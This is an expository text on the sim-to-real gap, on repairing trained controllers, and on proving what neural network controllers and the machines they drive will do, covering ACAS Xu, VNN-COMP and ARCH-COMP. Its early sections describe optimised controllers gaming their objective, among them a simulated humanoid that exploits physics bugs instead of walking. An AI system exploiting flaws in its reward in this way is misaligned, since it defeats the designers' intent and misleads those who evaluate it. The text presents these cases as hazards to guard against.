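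A string of 1,800 bits described each candidate. The genetic algorithm kept 50 candidates at a time, loaded each one into the real chip and played it ten half-second tones in random order. The fitness was essentially the difference between the circuit's average outputs for the two tones. An earlier version, which checked only whether the output counted as a logical 1 or 0, had failed. Thompson also had to adjust the formula so that a circuit that copied its input would score nothing.

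After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input. By about generation 4,100, its output looked flawless on the oscilloscope, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 for analysis. The whole run lasted two to three weeks. To find which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and checked whether performance fell. Only 32 of the 100 cells were needed. Several of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when they were fixed, in one case much worse. Thompson suspected that they influenced the circuit through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells.

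The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly across the temperatures it had been exposed to during evolution, a range of about 10°C around 31°C. At 43°C and at 23.5°C, its output began to flicker for one of the tones. When Thompson loaded the circuit into a different corner of the same chip, its fitness dropped by about 7%, and 100 more generations of evolution restored its fitness. Performance also fell on a second chip of the same type.

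Later analysis explained part of the circuit. The unconnected cells lay beside signal paths whose exact delays were critical. The timing depended on some small property of the chip that the analysts could not identify, and neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate components reproduced it. They did show that every high half of the input wave reset the circuit to a known state, so a sudden change of behaviour after months of use is very unlikely.

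The experiment shows that a search scored on real hardware can exploit any physical effect that raises the score, including effects absent from the designer's diagram. This finding does not extend to a trained network in a car, because the network's weights are numbers in a digital computer designed so that such effects do not alter the result. A copy on another processor of the same type should compute the same commands. Software trained in a simulator can instead exploit the simulator's errors.

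### From the simulator to orbit

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid that was supposed to learn to walk but instead exploited faults in the physics software to move forward without using its feet. Less dramatic simulation errors also matter. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a robot for reinforcement learning research, reports behaviour that earned high rewards in simulation but that the physical robot could not reproduce.

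As early as 1992, Harvey and colleagues recommended countermeasures: basing simulated sensors and motors on measurements, comparing simulator and robot regularly, varying the surroundings and, above all, adding noise. Thompson similarly planned to test each candidate circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only designs that worked on all of them would score well. Builders now use the term domain randomisation for varying the simulator's settings from run to run so that the controller can't rely on any one set of values.

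Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained a neural network entirely in simulation to point InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite launched in January 2025, and then tested it in orbit. Three electric wheels turn the satellite by spinning in the opposite direction. Once a second, the network takes in 39 numbers, including the pointing error and the wheel speeds, and sets the torque of each wheel.

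The builders varied the satellite's resistance to turning by 15% in either direction on each axis. They measured the noise of the real sensor types in a cooled vacuum chamber and trained with noise 20% stronger than they measured. They also assumed an error of up to 25% in the correction for the satellite's own magnetism, which was stronger than expected. The 25% margin helped when a planned software update was cancelled and only half the magnetic coils were available for the correction.

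The wheels still behaved in ways that nobody had simulated. After being switched on, each could take up to 20 seconds to respond to commands, and the three did not start together. At low speeds a wheel sometimes failed to respond and then jumped. The network nevertheless brought the satellite to within 1 degree of its target in every reported manoeuvre, though more slowly than in simulation. Six repeats of the same turn took 36 to 38 seconds to settle in the simulator and 44 to 96 seconds in orbit.

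InnoCube's standard controller, a feedback formula, reached the same 1-degree accuracy in only three of seven turns. This is weak evidence about formulas in general, because engineers had tuned it for a mission whose strictest accuracy requirement was 17 degrees, and Djebko and colleagues do not present the result as a fair comparison. The measurements also came from the satellite's gyroscopes alone, so they show only how well it followed its own estimate of its direction. Experimenting on a small satellite is also safer than on an aircraft, which has no safe state to fall back on if the controller fails. InnoCube can be left tumbling, and its solar panels still supply enough power.

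Builders can avoid the simulator by training on the machine itself. *STRIDE* (2026) proposes a method for humanoid robots that needs only minutes of experience and a reward computed from the onboard motion sensor. The method cut falls during training by 81% compared with a version that lacked two of its main features. Each fall requires a reset and wears the hardware. The Open Ant wore holes in its feet during training, which changed the robot its controller was learning to control. Builders cannot let a car or a passenger aircraft learn from real crashes.

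### Repairing a network

When a written rule is wrong, a developer finds the line and changes it, as with the 10 cm that the braking rule needed at low speeds. Correcting a network's output for one input usually changes its output for others too. Suppose the small braking network should command 4.4 m/s² instead of 4.1 at 20 m/s and 50 m. Raising the weight on one neuron's output, max(0, 0.21v − 0.06d − 0.4), from 1.5 to 1.875 adds the 0.3 m/s². It also adds 0.9 m/s² at 30 m/s and 60 m, where no change was wanted, and nothing at 10 m/s and 50 m, where the neuron is off. Retraining alters all 33 of the network's numbers at once.

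The version of Bora's humanoid with the corrected waist fell about twice as often as the twisted one. Starting a new stage of training also unintentionally reset the difficulty of the exercises. The robot had been practising speeds of up to 1.7 m/s, but the limit dropped to 1.0 m/s for 2,000 rounds of training, so skills it had practised only at higher speeds got no further practice. Bora did not measure how much the robot forgot, and warns that scores from different stages are not comparable because the exercises differed. The remedy is simply to save the difficulty settings along with the weights and compare all versions on one fixed test.

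Developers may also retrain a controller when the fault is in its specification, which retraining cannot fix. When Bora's robot failed to learn to lift one leg, seven changes to the reward and the training procedure made no difference. A geometric check found the fault in the example motion that the robot had to imitate. In the lifted pose, its centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of the standing foot, so any robot that copied the pose would fall over. Leaning the standing leg by 20 degrees reduced the offset to 2 cm, and the corrected motion kept the foot off the ground even without a learned controller.

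Djebko and colleagues had to change their network after launch, when the satellite's operators limited its rotation to 20 degrees per second. The original training had included no such limit. The builders first put hard caps on torque and wheel speed outside the network, and in that form it made its first successful manoeuvre on 30 October 2025. They then trained it for another billion simulated steps with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second. Because a network might escape this penalty by switching the wheels violently back and forth, they added another:

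50 · (change in wheel command)²

Commands range from −1 to 1, so switching one wheel from full reverse to full forward incurs a penalty of 50 · 2² = 200 points, while the best possible pointing earns about 21. The retrained network stayed within the limits in every reported test. A new speed limit required the builders to revise the reward, retrain the network and test it again.

A repair with a guarantee is possible when engineers can describe the faulty region exactly. For the braking network, they could leave the 33 numbers alone and add this term to the command:

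0.3 · max(0, 1 − |v − 20| − |d − 50|/5)

Five extra ReLU neurons can compute a correction term that adds the missing 0.3 m/s² at 20 m/s and 50 m. The term is exactly zero once the speed differs from those values by more than 1 m/s or the distance by more than 5 m, so commands outside that region cannot change. The car's path can still change outside the region, because the car leaves it at a slightly different speed. For a network that reads camera images, nobody can define a region such as "pedestrians in fog" as a range of pixel values.

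Bora used a more modest guarantee when adding inputs to the humanoid's network. The network grew from 253 inputs to 274, with all the new weights set to zero, so at first it computed the same commands as before, to within one part in 100,000. This guarantee ends when training resumes, because every weight can then change.

Retraining a controller can also make earlier evidence about its behaviour unreliable. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot controllers, discusses failure detectors that set their alarm threshold from recorded runs. Their statistical guarantee depends on future runs resembling the recorded ones, so it holds while the controller is frozen but weakens once developers train the controller against the detector. A mathematical proof about the old weights does not carry over to the new ones either, even if the engineers trained the network to make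 such proofs easier.

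## Proving what a neural network will output

The owner of a trained neural network has every weight, and so can prove things about its output that nobody could prove about a sealed component. Such a proof is hard because of the number of cases it has to cover.

The usual task is to prove that every input in a box (a range for each input) leads to an output in a safe set. For the small braking network, the box could be speeds of 15 to 25 m/s and distances of 5 to 10 m, where the car needs full braking. The safe set could be braking commands of at least 7.5 m/s².

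A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds.

### A network with two neurons

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a network computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

This is the absolute value of x, so y lies between 0 and 1. An engineer who does not know this wants to prove that y is at most 1.5.

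The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every possible output and some impossible ones. Its upper limit of 2 is more than 1.5, so the proof fails even though the property is true. An output of 2 is impossible because it would need x = 1 for one neuron and x = −1 for the other, and bounding the neurons separately ignores the fact that they share an input.

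Splitting the box at x = 0 repairs this:

- For x from 0 to 1, the network computes x + 0, so y lies between 0 and 1.
- For x from −1 to 0, it computes 0 − x, so y again lies between 0 and 1.

The two halves cover the whole box, so y never exceeds 1.5. The split works because neither neuron switches inside a half, which makes the network a linear formula there.

A neuron is undecided if some inputs in the box turn it on and others turn it off. With k undecided neurons there are up to 2^k combinations of on and off, each with its own linear formula. For 300 undecided neurons that is about 2 × 10^90 combinations, far too many to check one by one. Usually most of them cannot occur. The braking network's eight neurons have 256 conceivable combinations, but they divide the plane of speeds and distances into at most 37 pieces. A verifier's speed depends largely on how many combinations it can rule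 out at once.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle called 3-SAT lists conditions on yes/no variables, such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether any choice of values satisfies them all. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, a single neuron can check this condition:

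1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

The result is 0 when a and b are 0 and c is 1, the only combination that breaks the condition, and 1 for the other seven. Further neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1, for example by computing x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The network then outputs "all conditions satisfied" for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve every such puzzle quickly.

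Every complete verifier will probably be slow on some networks, since few computer scientists expect a method that is fast on all of them to exist. It may still be fast on the networks engineers train. Even networks built from puzzles can be manageable. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers, included 100 such networks, with up to 100 variables each. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools solved all 100, while the next best solved 59.

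A controller made of readable rules can be just as hard to verify as an opaque one, because a 3-SAT puzzle is itself a list of short conditions that anyone can read. The theorem is therefore not an argument against opaque controllers in particular. Fisher made a similar point about the agent with 100,000 rules. Ordinary programs can be even harder to verify, because no method can decide for every program with loops whether it will stop. A ReLU network has no loops and a finite number of linear pieces, so a complete verifier always finishes eventually.

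### Linear bounds, then splitting

The verifier α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026. Its developers Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how it encloses each undecided neuron between two straight lines. If the neuron's input z ranges from a negative number ℓ to a positive number u, then

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

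where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the neuron's outputs at the two ends of the range. A decided neuron is already linear and needs no approximation.

In the two-neuron network, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Because these bounds are still formulas in x, their x terms cancel when added, leaving exactly 1. This proves that y is at most 1 without any splitting.

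A third neuron makes the problem harder:

w = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

The lowest value of w is 0, and the engineer wants to prove that w never falls below −0.25. The verifier would go through these steps:

1. **Search for a counterexample.** It starts from many values of x and moves each one in the direction that lowers w. A single value of w below −0.25 would refute the property and end the run, but there is none.
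2. **Bound the input of each neuron.** Here x and −x range from −1 to 1, and 2x − 1 ranges from −3 to 1, so all three neurons are undecided.
3. **Replace the neurons with lines.** To get a lower bound on w, it uses the lower line for each neuron that is added and the upper line for each neuron that is subtracted. This gives w ≥ α₁x − α₂x − (x + 1)/2.
4. **Choose the slopes.** With both slopes at 0, the bound falls to −1 at x = 1. With α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 0, the x terms cancel and the bound is −0.5 everywhere. That is the best these lines can do, and it is not enough.
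5. **Split the box and repeat.** For x from −1 to 0, only the second neuron is on, so w = −x, which is at least 0. For x from 0 to 1, the third neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1 and its upper line is simply x, so w ≥ x − x = 0. Both halves pass, which proves the property.

Computer scientists call step 5 branch and bound. In a deeper network, the verifier applies step 3 one layer at a time, from the output back to the inputs. This produces one linear formula in the inputs, however many layers there are. The verifier can easily find the formula's minimum over a box by setting each input with a positive coefficient to the low end of its range and each input with a negative coefficient to the high end.

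One such pass takes about as much computation as computing a gradient once during training, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once. The verifier can multiply each input's range by the size of its coefficient and split the input with the largest product. Splitting inputs works when there are only a handful, but not for thousands of pixels. For those, α,β-CROWN can split on a neuron instead, assuming that it is on in one branch and off in the other.

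If the verifier runs out of time, it returns "unknown", and the property is neither proved nor disproved. Better bounds would make this less common. *(DNN)^2* (Rosen, 2026) describes the existing linear and semidefinite approximations as overly conservative and proposes a tighter one that often matched the exact answer in experiments.

### Collision avoidance in 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For each combination of positions and speeds, its developers computed a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. They stored the scores in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether it would fit on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores.

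The result was 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights, and all 45 together take less than 3 megabytes. A network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores each possible piece of advice, and the aircraft follows the one with the lowest score. Compression made the system little harder to read, since nobody could have read the reasons for a turn from hundreds of millions of table entries either. But an engineer could check the table one entry at a time.

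Katz and colleagues built the verifier Reluplex and tested it on these networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It lets neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into on and off cases only when repeated repairs fail.

One of the ten properties the team wrote requires that a network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching almost head-on. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks on which the team checked it. Across all ten properties, it completed 130 proofs, found 36 counterexamples and ran out of time in five cases. All but one of the counterexamples were to the same property, under which "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A network that violates this property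 advises a turn where none seems necessary.

The longest single proof took about 50 hours. It showed that one network advises "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far enough away, within stated ranges of angle and speed. Reluplex made about 550,000 splits for this proof, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 combinations.

By 2025 the same kind of proof had become routine. VNN-COMP used 186 ACAS Xu problems, which included checking four of the properties on all 45 networks, and allowed 116 seconds per problem. Three tools solved all 186, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. One of these tools, nnenum, ran without a graphics processor, so faster graphics processors don't explain all of the progress. Engineers can now run these checks from MATLAB by following MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

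This is strong evidence against the claim that opaque controllers are always very difficult to analyse. The proofs succeeded even though no one can say what an individual ACAS Xu neuron stands for. However, each proof covers only the advice a network gives at a single moment. Whether two aircraft following that advice will miss each other is a closed-loop question, which Sasaki and co-authors assign to a separate competition.

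### How large a network can be

VNN-COMP provides the best available evidence of what these methods can do. In 2025 it had 16 regular sets of problems, each of which at least half of the participants had voted for, and nine extended sets. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers scaled the scores so that the best tool on each set received 100.

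On the regular sets, α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT (1,430.2), PyRAT (1,228.4) and CORA (987.2). NNV, nnenum and SobolBox followed. Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition, which had 24 regular and six extended sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN won again, and Vibecheck came second. Two researchers used the AI coding tool Claude Code to write Vibecheck over two months.

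These are some of the results of α,β-CROWN in 2025:

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated drone's controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
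| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Across the regular sets, the tool solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, and all 124 unsolved problems involved image classifiers. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool solved every problem for the largest network in the table but failed on more than a third of those for the transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 weights.

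The choice of problems is part of the explanation. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel change, which leaves most neurons either always on or always off. For the transformers, the proposers had already removed every problem that a simple method could prove or for which a quick search found a counterexample. Transformers also multiply computed values together, and linear bounds fit a product less tightly than they fit a ReLU.

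Comparing networks of one type on the same task is a fairer test of size. Ladner and colleagues describe such a comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with the verifier α,β-CROWN allowed 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 pictures. When every colour value could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of pictures for one network and 14.3% for a wider version. When the values could change by up to 8 steps, the figure was 1.3% for both widths, so size had no visible effect.

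All of these networks were trained to make proofs easier, which lowers their accuracy on unaltered pictures. Networks trained without this aim classify about 95% of such pictures correctly. The narrower network for 2-step changes classified 83.5% correctly, and for 66.0% the verifier could also prove that no permitted change would alter the correct answer. For the narrower 8-step network, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

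Models that drive cars or move robots from camera images are far larger. OpenVLA, a robot-arm model from 2024, has 7 billion weights, and Alpamayo 1, which NVIDIA released for driving research, has about 10 billion. These models have 50 to 70 times as many weights as VGG-16 and thousands of times as many as the CIFAR-100 networks. Many controllers that work from a few measured quantities are much smaller. The network Guo and colleagues trained to land a simulated spacecraft has about 10,000 weights, slightly fewer than one ACAS Xu network. For a controller of that size, an engineer can reasonably expect a proof or a counterexample.

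### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verifiers model a network with exact real-number arithmetic, but the onboard computer rounds every result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart. Subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0, while subtracting it before adding the 1 leaves 1. Networks rarely contain such large values, but they add up thousands of products, and different processors add them in different orders. A network proved to stay at or below 1.5 might therefore output 1.5000001 in the aircraft.

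In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They published two rankings of verifiers, one that checked counterexamples strictly and one that allowed an error of one millionth. The choice mattered most for NNV on the CIFAR-100 networks, where it had 190 accepted proofs and the top score in the strict ranking. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as false and its score fell to zero.

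The organisers changed the rules for 2026 and now run every counterexample in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results repeatable but does not establish what the network would output in a different environment.

Engineers can often keep rounding errors from invalidating a proof by proving a tighter bound than they need. The linear bounds showed that the two-neuron network's output stays at or below 1, so rounding errors of a millionth cannot push it past 1.5. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, so its bounds also hold for the rounded arithmetic. If engineers store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, they change the network and need a new proof.

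Verifiers can also contain bugs. In 2025 one VNN-COMP set consisted of 50 problems, each with a hidden counterexample, so none could be correctly proved. CORA still reported 18 of them as proved, and NeuralSAT 12. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers had designed the set. Kaulen and colleagues want tools eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier. Such proofs would matter more to a certifying authority than faster verification.

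### Nobody can specify "contains a pedestrian"

The ACAS Xu properties could be written because each input has a meaning. "Straight ahead and 1,500 to 1,800 feet away" translates directly into ranges for an angle and a distance. For a camera image, the corresponding property would be that the network reports a pedestrian whenever the image contains one. To check this, a verifier needs the set of images containing a pedestrian to be defined by conditions on pixel values, and nobody knows how to write those conditions. They are the missing low-level requirement that Aravantinos and Diehl described.

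Ranges of pixel values don't correspond to what pictures show. If a pedestrian moves slightly to the left, thousands of values change but the correct answer stays the same. Yet changing a few dozen values can remove a distant pedestrian from the picture.

Researchers therefore prove weaker properties. The most common is that a network keeps the known label of a photograph when every pixel changes by a small amount. A VNN-COMP problem set for YOLO, a type of network that finds objects in images, uses a version in which at least one of the network's boxes must still mark the same object despite the noise. To make this feasible, the proposers cut the images to 52 × 52 pixels and replaced most of the network with a much smaller one. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved the property in 61 of the 72 problems and left the other 11 unresolved.

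Such proofs cover only images close to the chosen photographs, and the range they cover can be tiny. Each problem in the MetaRoom set is to determine whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 20 m/s covers in half a microsecond.

Even the weaker property can fail. α,β-CROWN was tested on 45 problems involving networks that read German traffic signs, with pixel changes of between 1 and 15 steps. It found counterexamples in 43 and proved none. The networks were unusual because most of their weights were restricted to +1 or −1 to save computing power, so the result may not carry over to other designs.

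Another approach links the pixels to a physical quantity by adding another network. In one VNN-COMP set, a generator network produces an image of a vehicle from its distance and four numbers that represent the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs, so an engineer can specify the property that matters for braking, which is that the estimated distance must be close to the true one. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 21 problems, proving the property in nine and finding counterexamples in 12.

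These proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the given ranges. They don't cover fog or a dirty lens if the generator never learned to reproduce their effects. Someone still has to judge whether the generated images resemble what the camera will record. That judgement depends on testing, whether the detector is readable or a neural network.

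## Proving what the controlled machine will do

A car can crash even if a proof about its network's output is correct. Suppose a verifier proves that the small braking network commands at least 7.5 m/s² of braking at every speed from 15 to 25 m/s and every distance from 5 to 10 m. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 10 m from the obstacle, then brakes almost fully but still hits it, because it needs at least 25 m to stop. The network's earlier commands let the car get that close. Each command changes the car's speed and distance, which are the network's next inputs, so a proof about the car's behaviour has to cover the closed loop of network and car over time.

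Engineers begin with a set of starting states, for example a car travelling at 19 to 21 m/s, 48 to 52 m from an obstacle. The reachable set contains every state the closed loop can reach from them. If the car does not touch the obstacle in any reachable state, none of the starting states can lead to a collision.

### Limits that apply to every method

In the 1990s Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata in general. No program can determine, for every such system, whether it can reach a given state. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the safety question is undecidable for any plant with nonlinear equations, such as the aircraft in ACAS Xu, whether or not the controller is a neural network.

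*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that no method can determine, for every network, whether one of its outputs will ever equal a given number, even when the plant is so simple that it only passes the network's output back as its next input. This holds even if the loop starts from a single state and the networks are limited to three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers of ReLU neurons and whole-number weights.

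The proof turns a two-counter machine, a simple kind of computer, into a network. The machine runs a list of instructions, each of which adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, or jumps to another line if it is zero. The network's three numbers are the current line number and the values of the two counters, and each pass through the network carries out one instruction. The loop therefore reaches the last line exactly when the program stops, and no method can determine for every such program whether it stops.

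Schilling and Zimmermann have also built two-counter machines from decision trees with conditions as simple as x ≤ c. Replacing a network with readable rules would therefore not make the question decidable.

Both results hold only if the loop may run forever and the numbers may grow without limit. For ten steps of a plant this simple, a verifier can join ten copies of the network end to end and check them as one larger network. For realistic plants, tools compute an over-approximation of the reachable set, which includes every state the machine can reach and possibly others. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, the machine can't reach one. If it does contain some, the tool can split the starting states or search for a run that fails, much as verifiers of single outputs do, but it may still return "unknown".

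### Ten steps of a small loop

Suppose a machine has one state x, which the controller tries to bring to zero:

x_next = x − 0.5·u, with u = x

Each step halves x. If x starts between −1 and 1, after ten steps it lies within about 0.001 of zero.

A crude tool might bound the state and the command separately. At the first step, x and u both lie between −1 and 1, so the tool bounds x − 0.5u between −1.5 and 1.5. Reaching 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = −1 at the same time, which is impossible because u equals x. The error compounds at every step, and after ten steps the bound is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Each step of the calculation is sound, but the final bound is about 59,000 times too wide.

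The remedy is to keep the command u as a formula in the state x. If the controller is a neural network, the linear bounds used to verify a single output can supply that formula. If u lies within 0.1 of x, for example, then x_next lies within 0.05 of 0.5x, and the bound on x falls from 1 to 0.55 after one step, 0.325 after two and 0.101 after ten. Li and colleagues do this by describing the controller and the plant as one chain of elementary operations, so that α,β-CROWN can propagate the linear bounds through both.

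With several state variables, a tool can also lose the relations among them. The smallest upright box that holds a square turned by 45 degrees is 1.41 times as wide as the square. If the tool draws a new box around the old one after every such turn, the box is 32 times too wide after ten turns, although turning does not change the square's size. Many tools therefore avoid boxes. Some use Taylor models, which express the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error range.

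A tool can also work backwards from the crash, computing the states from which the loop could reach it and checking that no starting state is among them. Working backwards through a network is hard because many inputs can lead to the same output. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis.

### The 2026 competition

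ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify machines in motion. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the category for neural controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. CORA represents sets of states with polynomials. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both use Taylor models of the plant, which CROWN-Reach combines with bounds from α,β-CROWN. immrax represents the reachable set as a single path of a larger system.

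All the controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The table gives each tool's result and its running time in seconds. A dash means the developers reported no result.

| Task | Hidden layers × neurons | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 × 20 | 5 s | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.1 | proved, 0.5 |
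| Cart on a spring, ReLU | 3 layers | 20 s | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | – | proved, 65.6 |
| Cart on a spring, tanh | 3 × 20 | 5 s | proved, 2.4 | proved, 5.9 | proved, 0.04 | proved, 0.1 |
| Cart on a spring, sigmoid | 3 × 20 | 5 s | proved, 4.7 | proved, 7.1 | proved, 0.04 | proved, 0.1 |
| Steering a simple car | 1 × 500 | 10 s | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | – | proved, 7.1 |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 5 × 20 (nine networks) | 10 s | 3 proved, 5 violated, under 0.3 each | 3 proved, 5 violated, under 0.4 each | – | 2 proved, 2 violated, under 0.1 each |
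| Single pendulum | small | 1 s | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | violated, 0.03 | proved, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, looser limits | small | 1 s | unknown, 5.6 | proved, 67.3 | – | proved, 824.7 |
| Double pendulum, tighter limits | small | 0.4 s | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | – | violated, 0.4 |
| Airplane | small | 2 s | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | – | violated, 1.9 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 3 × 64 | 3 s | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | unclear, 0.9 | proved, 7.2 |
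| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | 5 s | proved, 33.4 | proved, 3,465.8 | – | unknown, 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | 40 s | unknown, 95.0 | – | – | unknown, 7.5 |
| Navigation, standard training | 2 × 64 | 6 s | proved, 411.6 | proved, 134.9 | – | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 2 × 64 | 6 s | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22.5 | proved, 32.6 | proved, 7.6 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | small | 10 s | proved for a smaller starting set, 227.2 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |

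In the cruise control task, a car follows another that suddenly slows down. The follower must stay at least 10 m plus 1.4 seconds of travel behind, which is 52 m at 30 m/s. CORA took about three seconds to prove that the follower keeps this distance for the next five seconds, during which the network issues 50 commands. The proof covers every starting gap from 79 to 100 m, but only starting speeds from 30 to 30.2 m/s for the follower.

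In the navigation task, a robot must avoid an obstacle and be in the goal area after six seconds. The developers trained two networks of the same size for this task. They trained the first in the standard way, on single states, and the second on whole sets of states, so that small differences in the input had less effect on the second network's commands. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard network and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. Neither network is human-readable, so readability does not explain the 180-fold difference. Engineers who expect to need a proof can train a network to make verification easier.

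On the docking task, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew so quickly that the tool could not determine whether the property held. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear specification, a speed limit that is 0.2 m/s at the target and rises linearly with distance. The tools track positions and velocities along two axes, so speed and distance must each be calculated as the square root of a sum of squares. The starting states may add to the difficulty. A spacecraft that starts 99 m away at the highest allowed starting speed moves at 0.396 m/s, where the limit is 0.403 m/s, so an over-approximation that overstates its speed by 2% breaks the limit. JuliaReach proved the property after its developers halved the range of starting speeds, which raises that margin from 0.007 to 0.2 m/s.

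The single pendulum shows how much the rest of the loop matters. Three tools proved that the controller meets its specification with a new command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that updates continuously, and under that assumption it found a violation. The network was the same in both cases. (For attitude control, the published table lists a violation by immrax, while the accompanying text reports a proof.)

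Some failures are not caused by the network. In the collision-avoidance task, an aircraft starts 129 to 133 ft above another, descends towards it, and must stay more than 100 ft away for ten seconds. The tools found violations at descent rates of 25.5 and 28.5 ft/s. At these rates, an aircraft that starts 129 ft above the other is less than 100 ft away after two seconds, even with the strongest upward acceleration the task permits, so no controller could have passed.

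Tools for proving what a controlled machine will do are far behind those for checking a network's single outputs, which can handle some networks with millions of weights. One reason is that small errors pass through the control loop again and again. In the cart-pole problem, the controller sends a command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in ten seconds, and only CORA proved anything about the system. Progress has also been slower. The tools solved almost the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

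### Proofs without a time limit

*Vancomycert* (2026), a study of an automated drug-dosing system, explains that most reachability tools cover only a limited time because approximation errors accumulate from step to step. Sometimes, though, analysing a single step is enough to prove a guarantee for unlimited time. In the ten-step example, with u within 0.1 of x, every state between −1 and 1 moves to one between −0.55 and 0.55. The new range lies inside the original one, so the same argument applies to every later step and the state never leaves the original range. Control engineers call such a range forward-invariant.

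Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, look for forward-invariant sets for an authority that receives a finished controller and cannot retrain it. Such a set is rarely the box that α,β-CROWN needs, so they train a second, invertible network that distorts the state space until a box is forward-invariant. α,β-CROWN then proves that any state in the box is still in it one step later. The method succeeded on all 45 test systems. A comparison method succeeded on none, but they had to adapt it from a different problem.

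A barrier function B separates the starting states from the dangerous ones. It has to satisfy three conditions:

1. B is zero or negative at every starting state.
2. B is positive at every dangerous state.
3. Wherever B is zero, it is falling as the machine moves.

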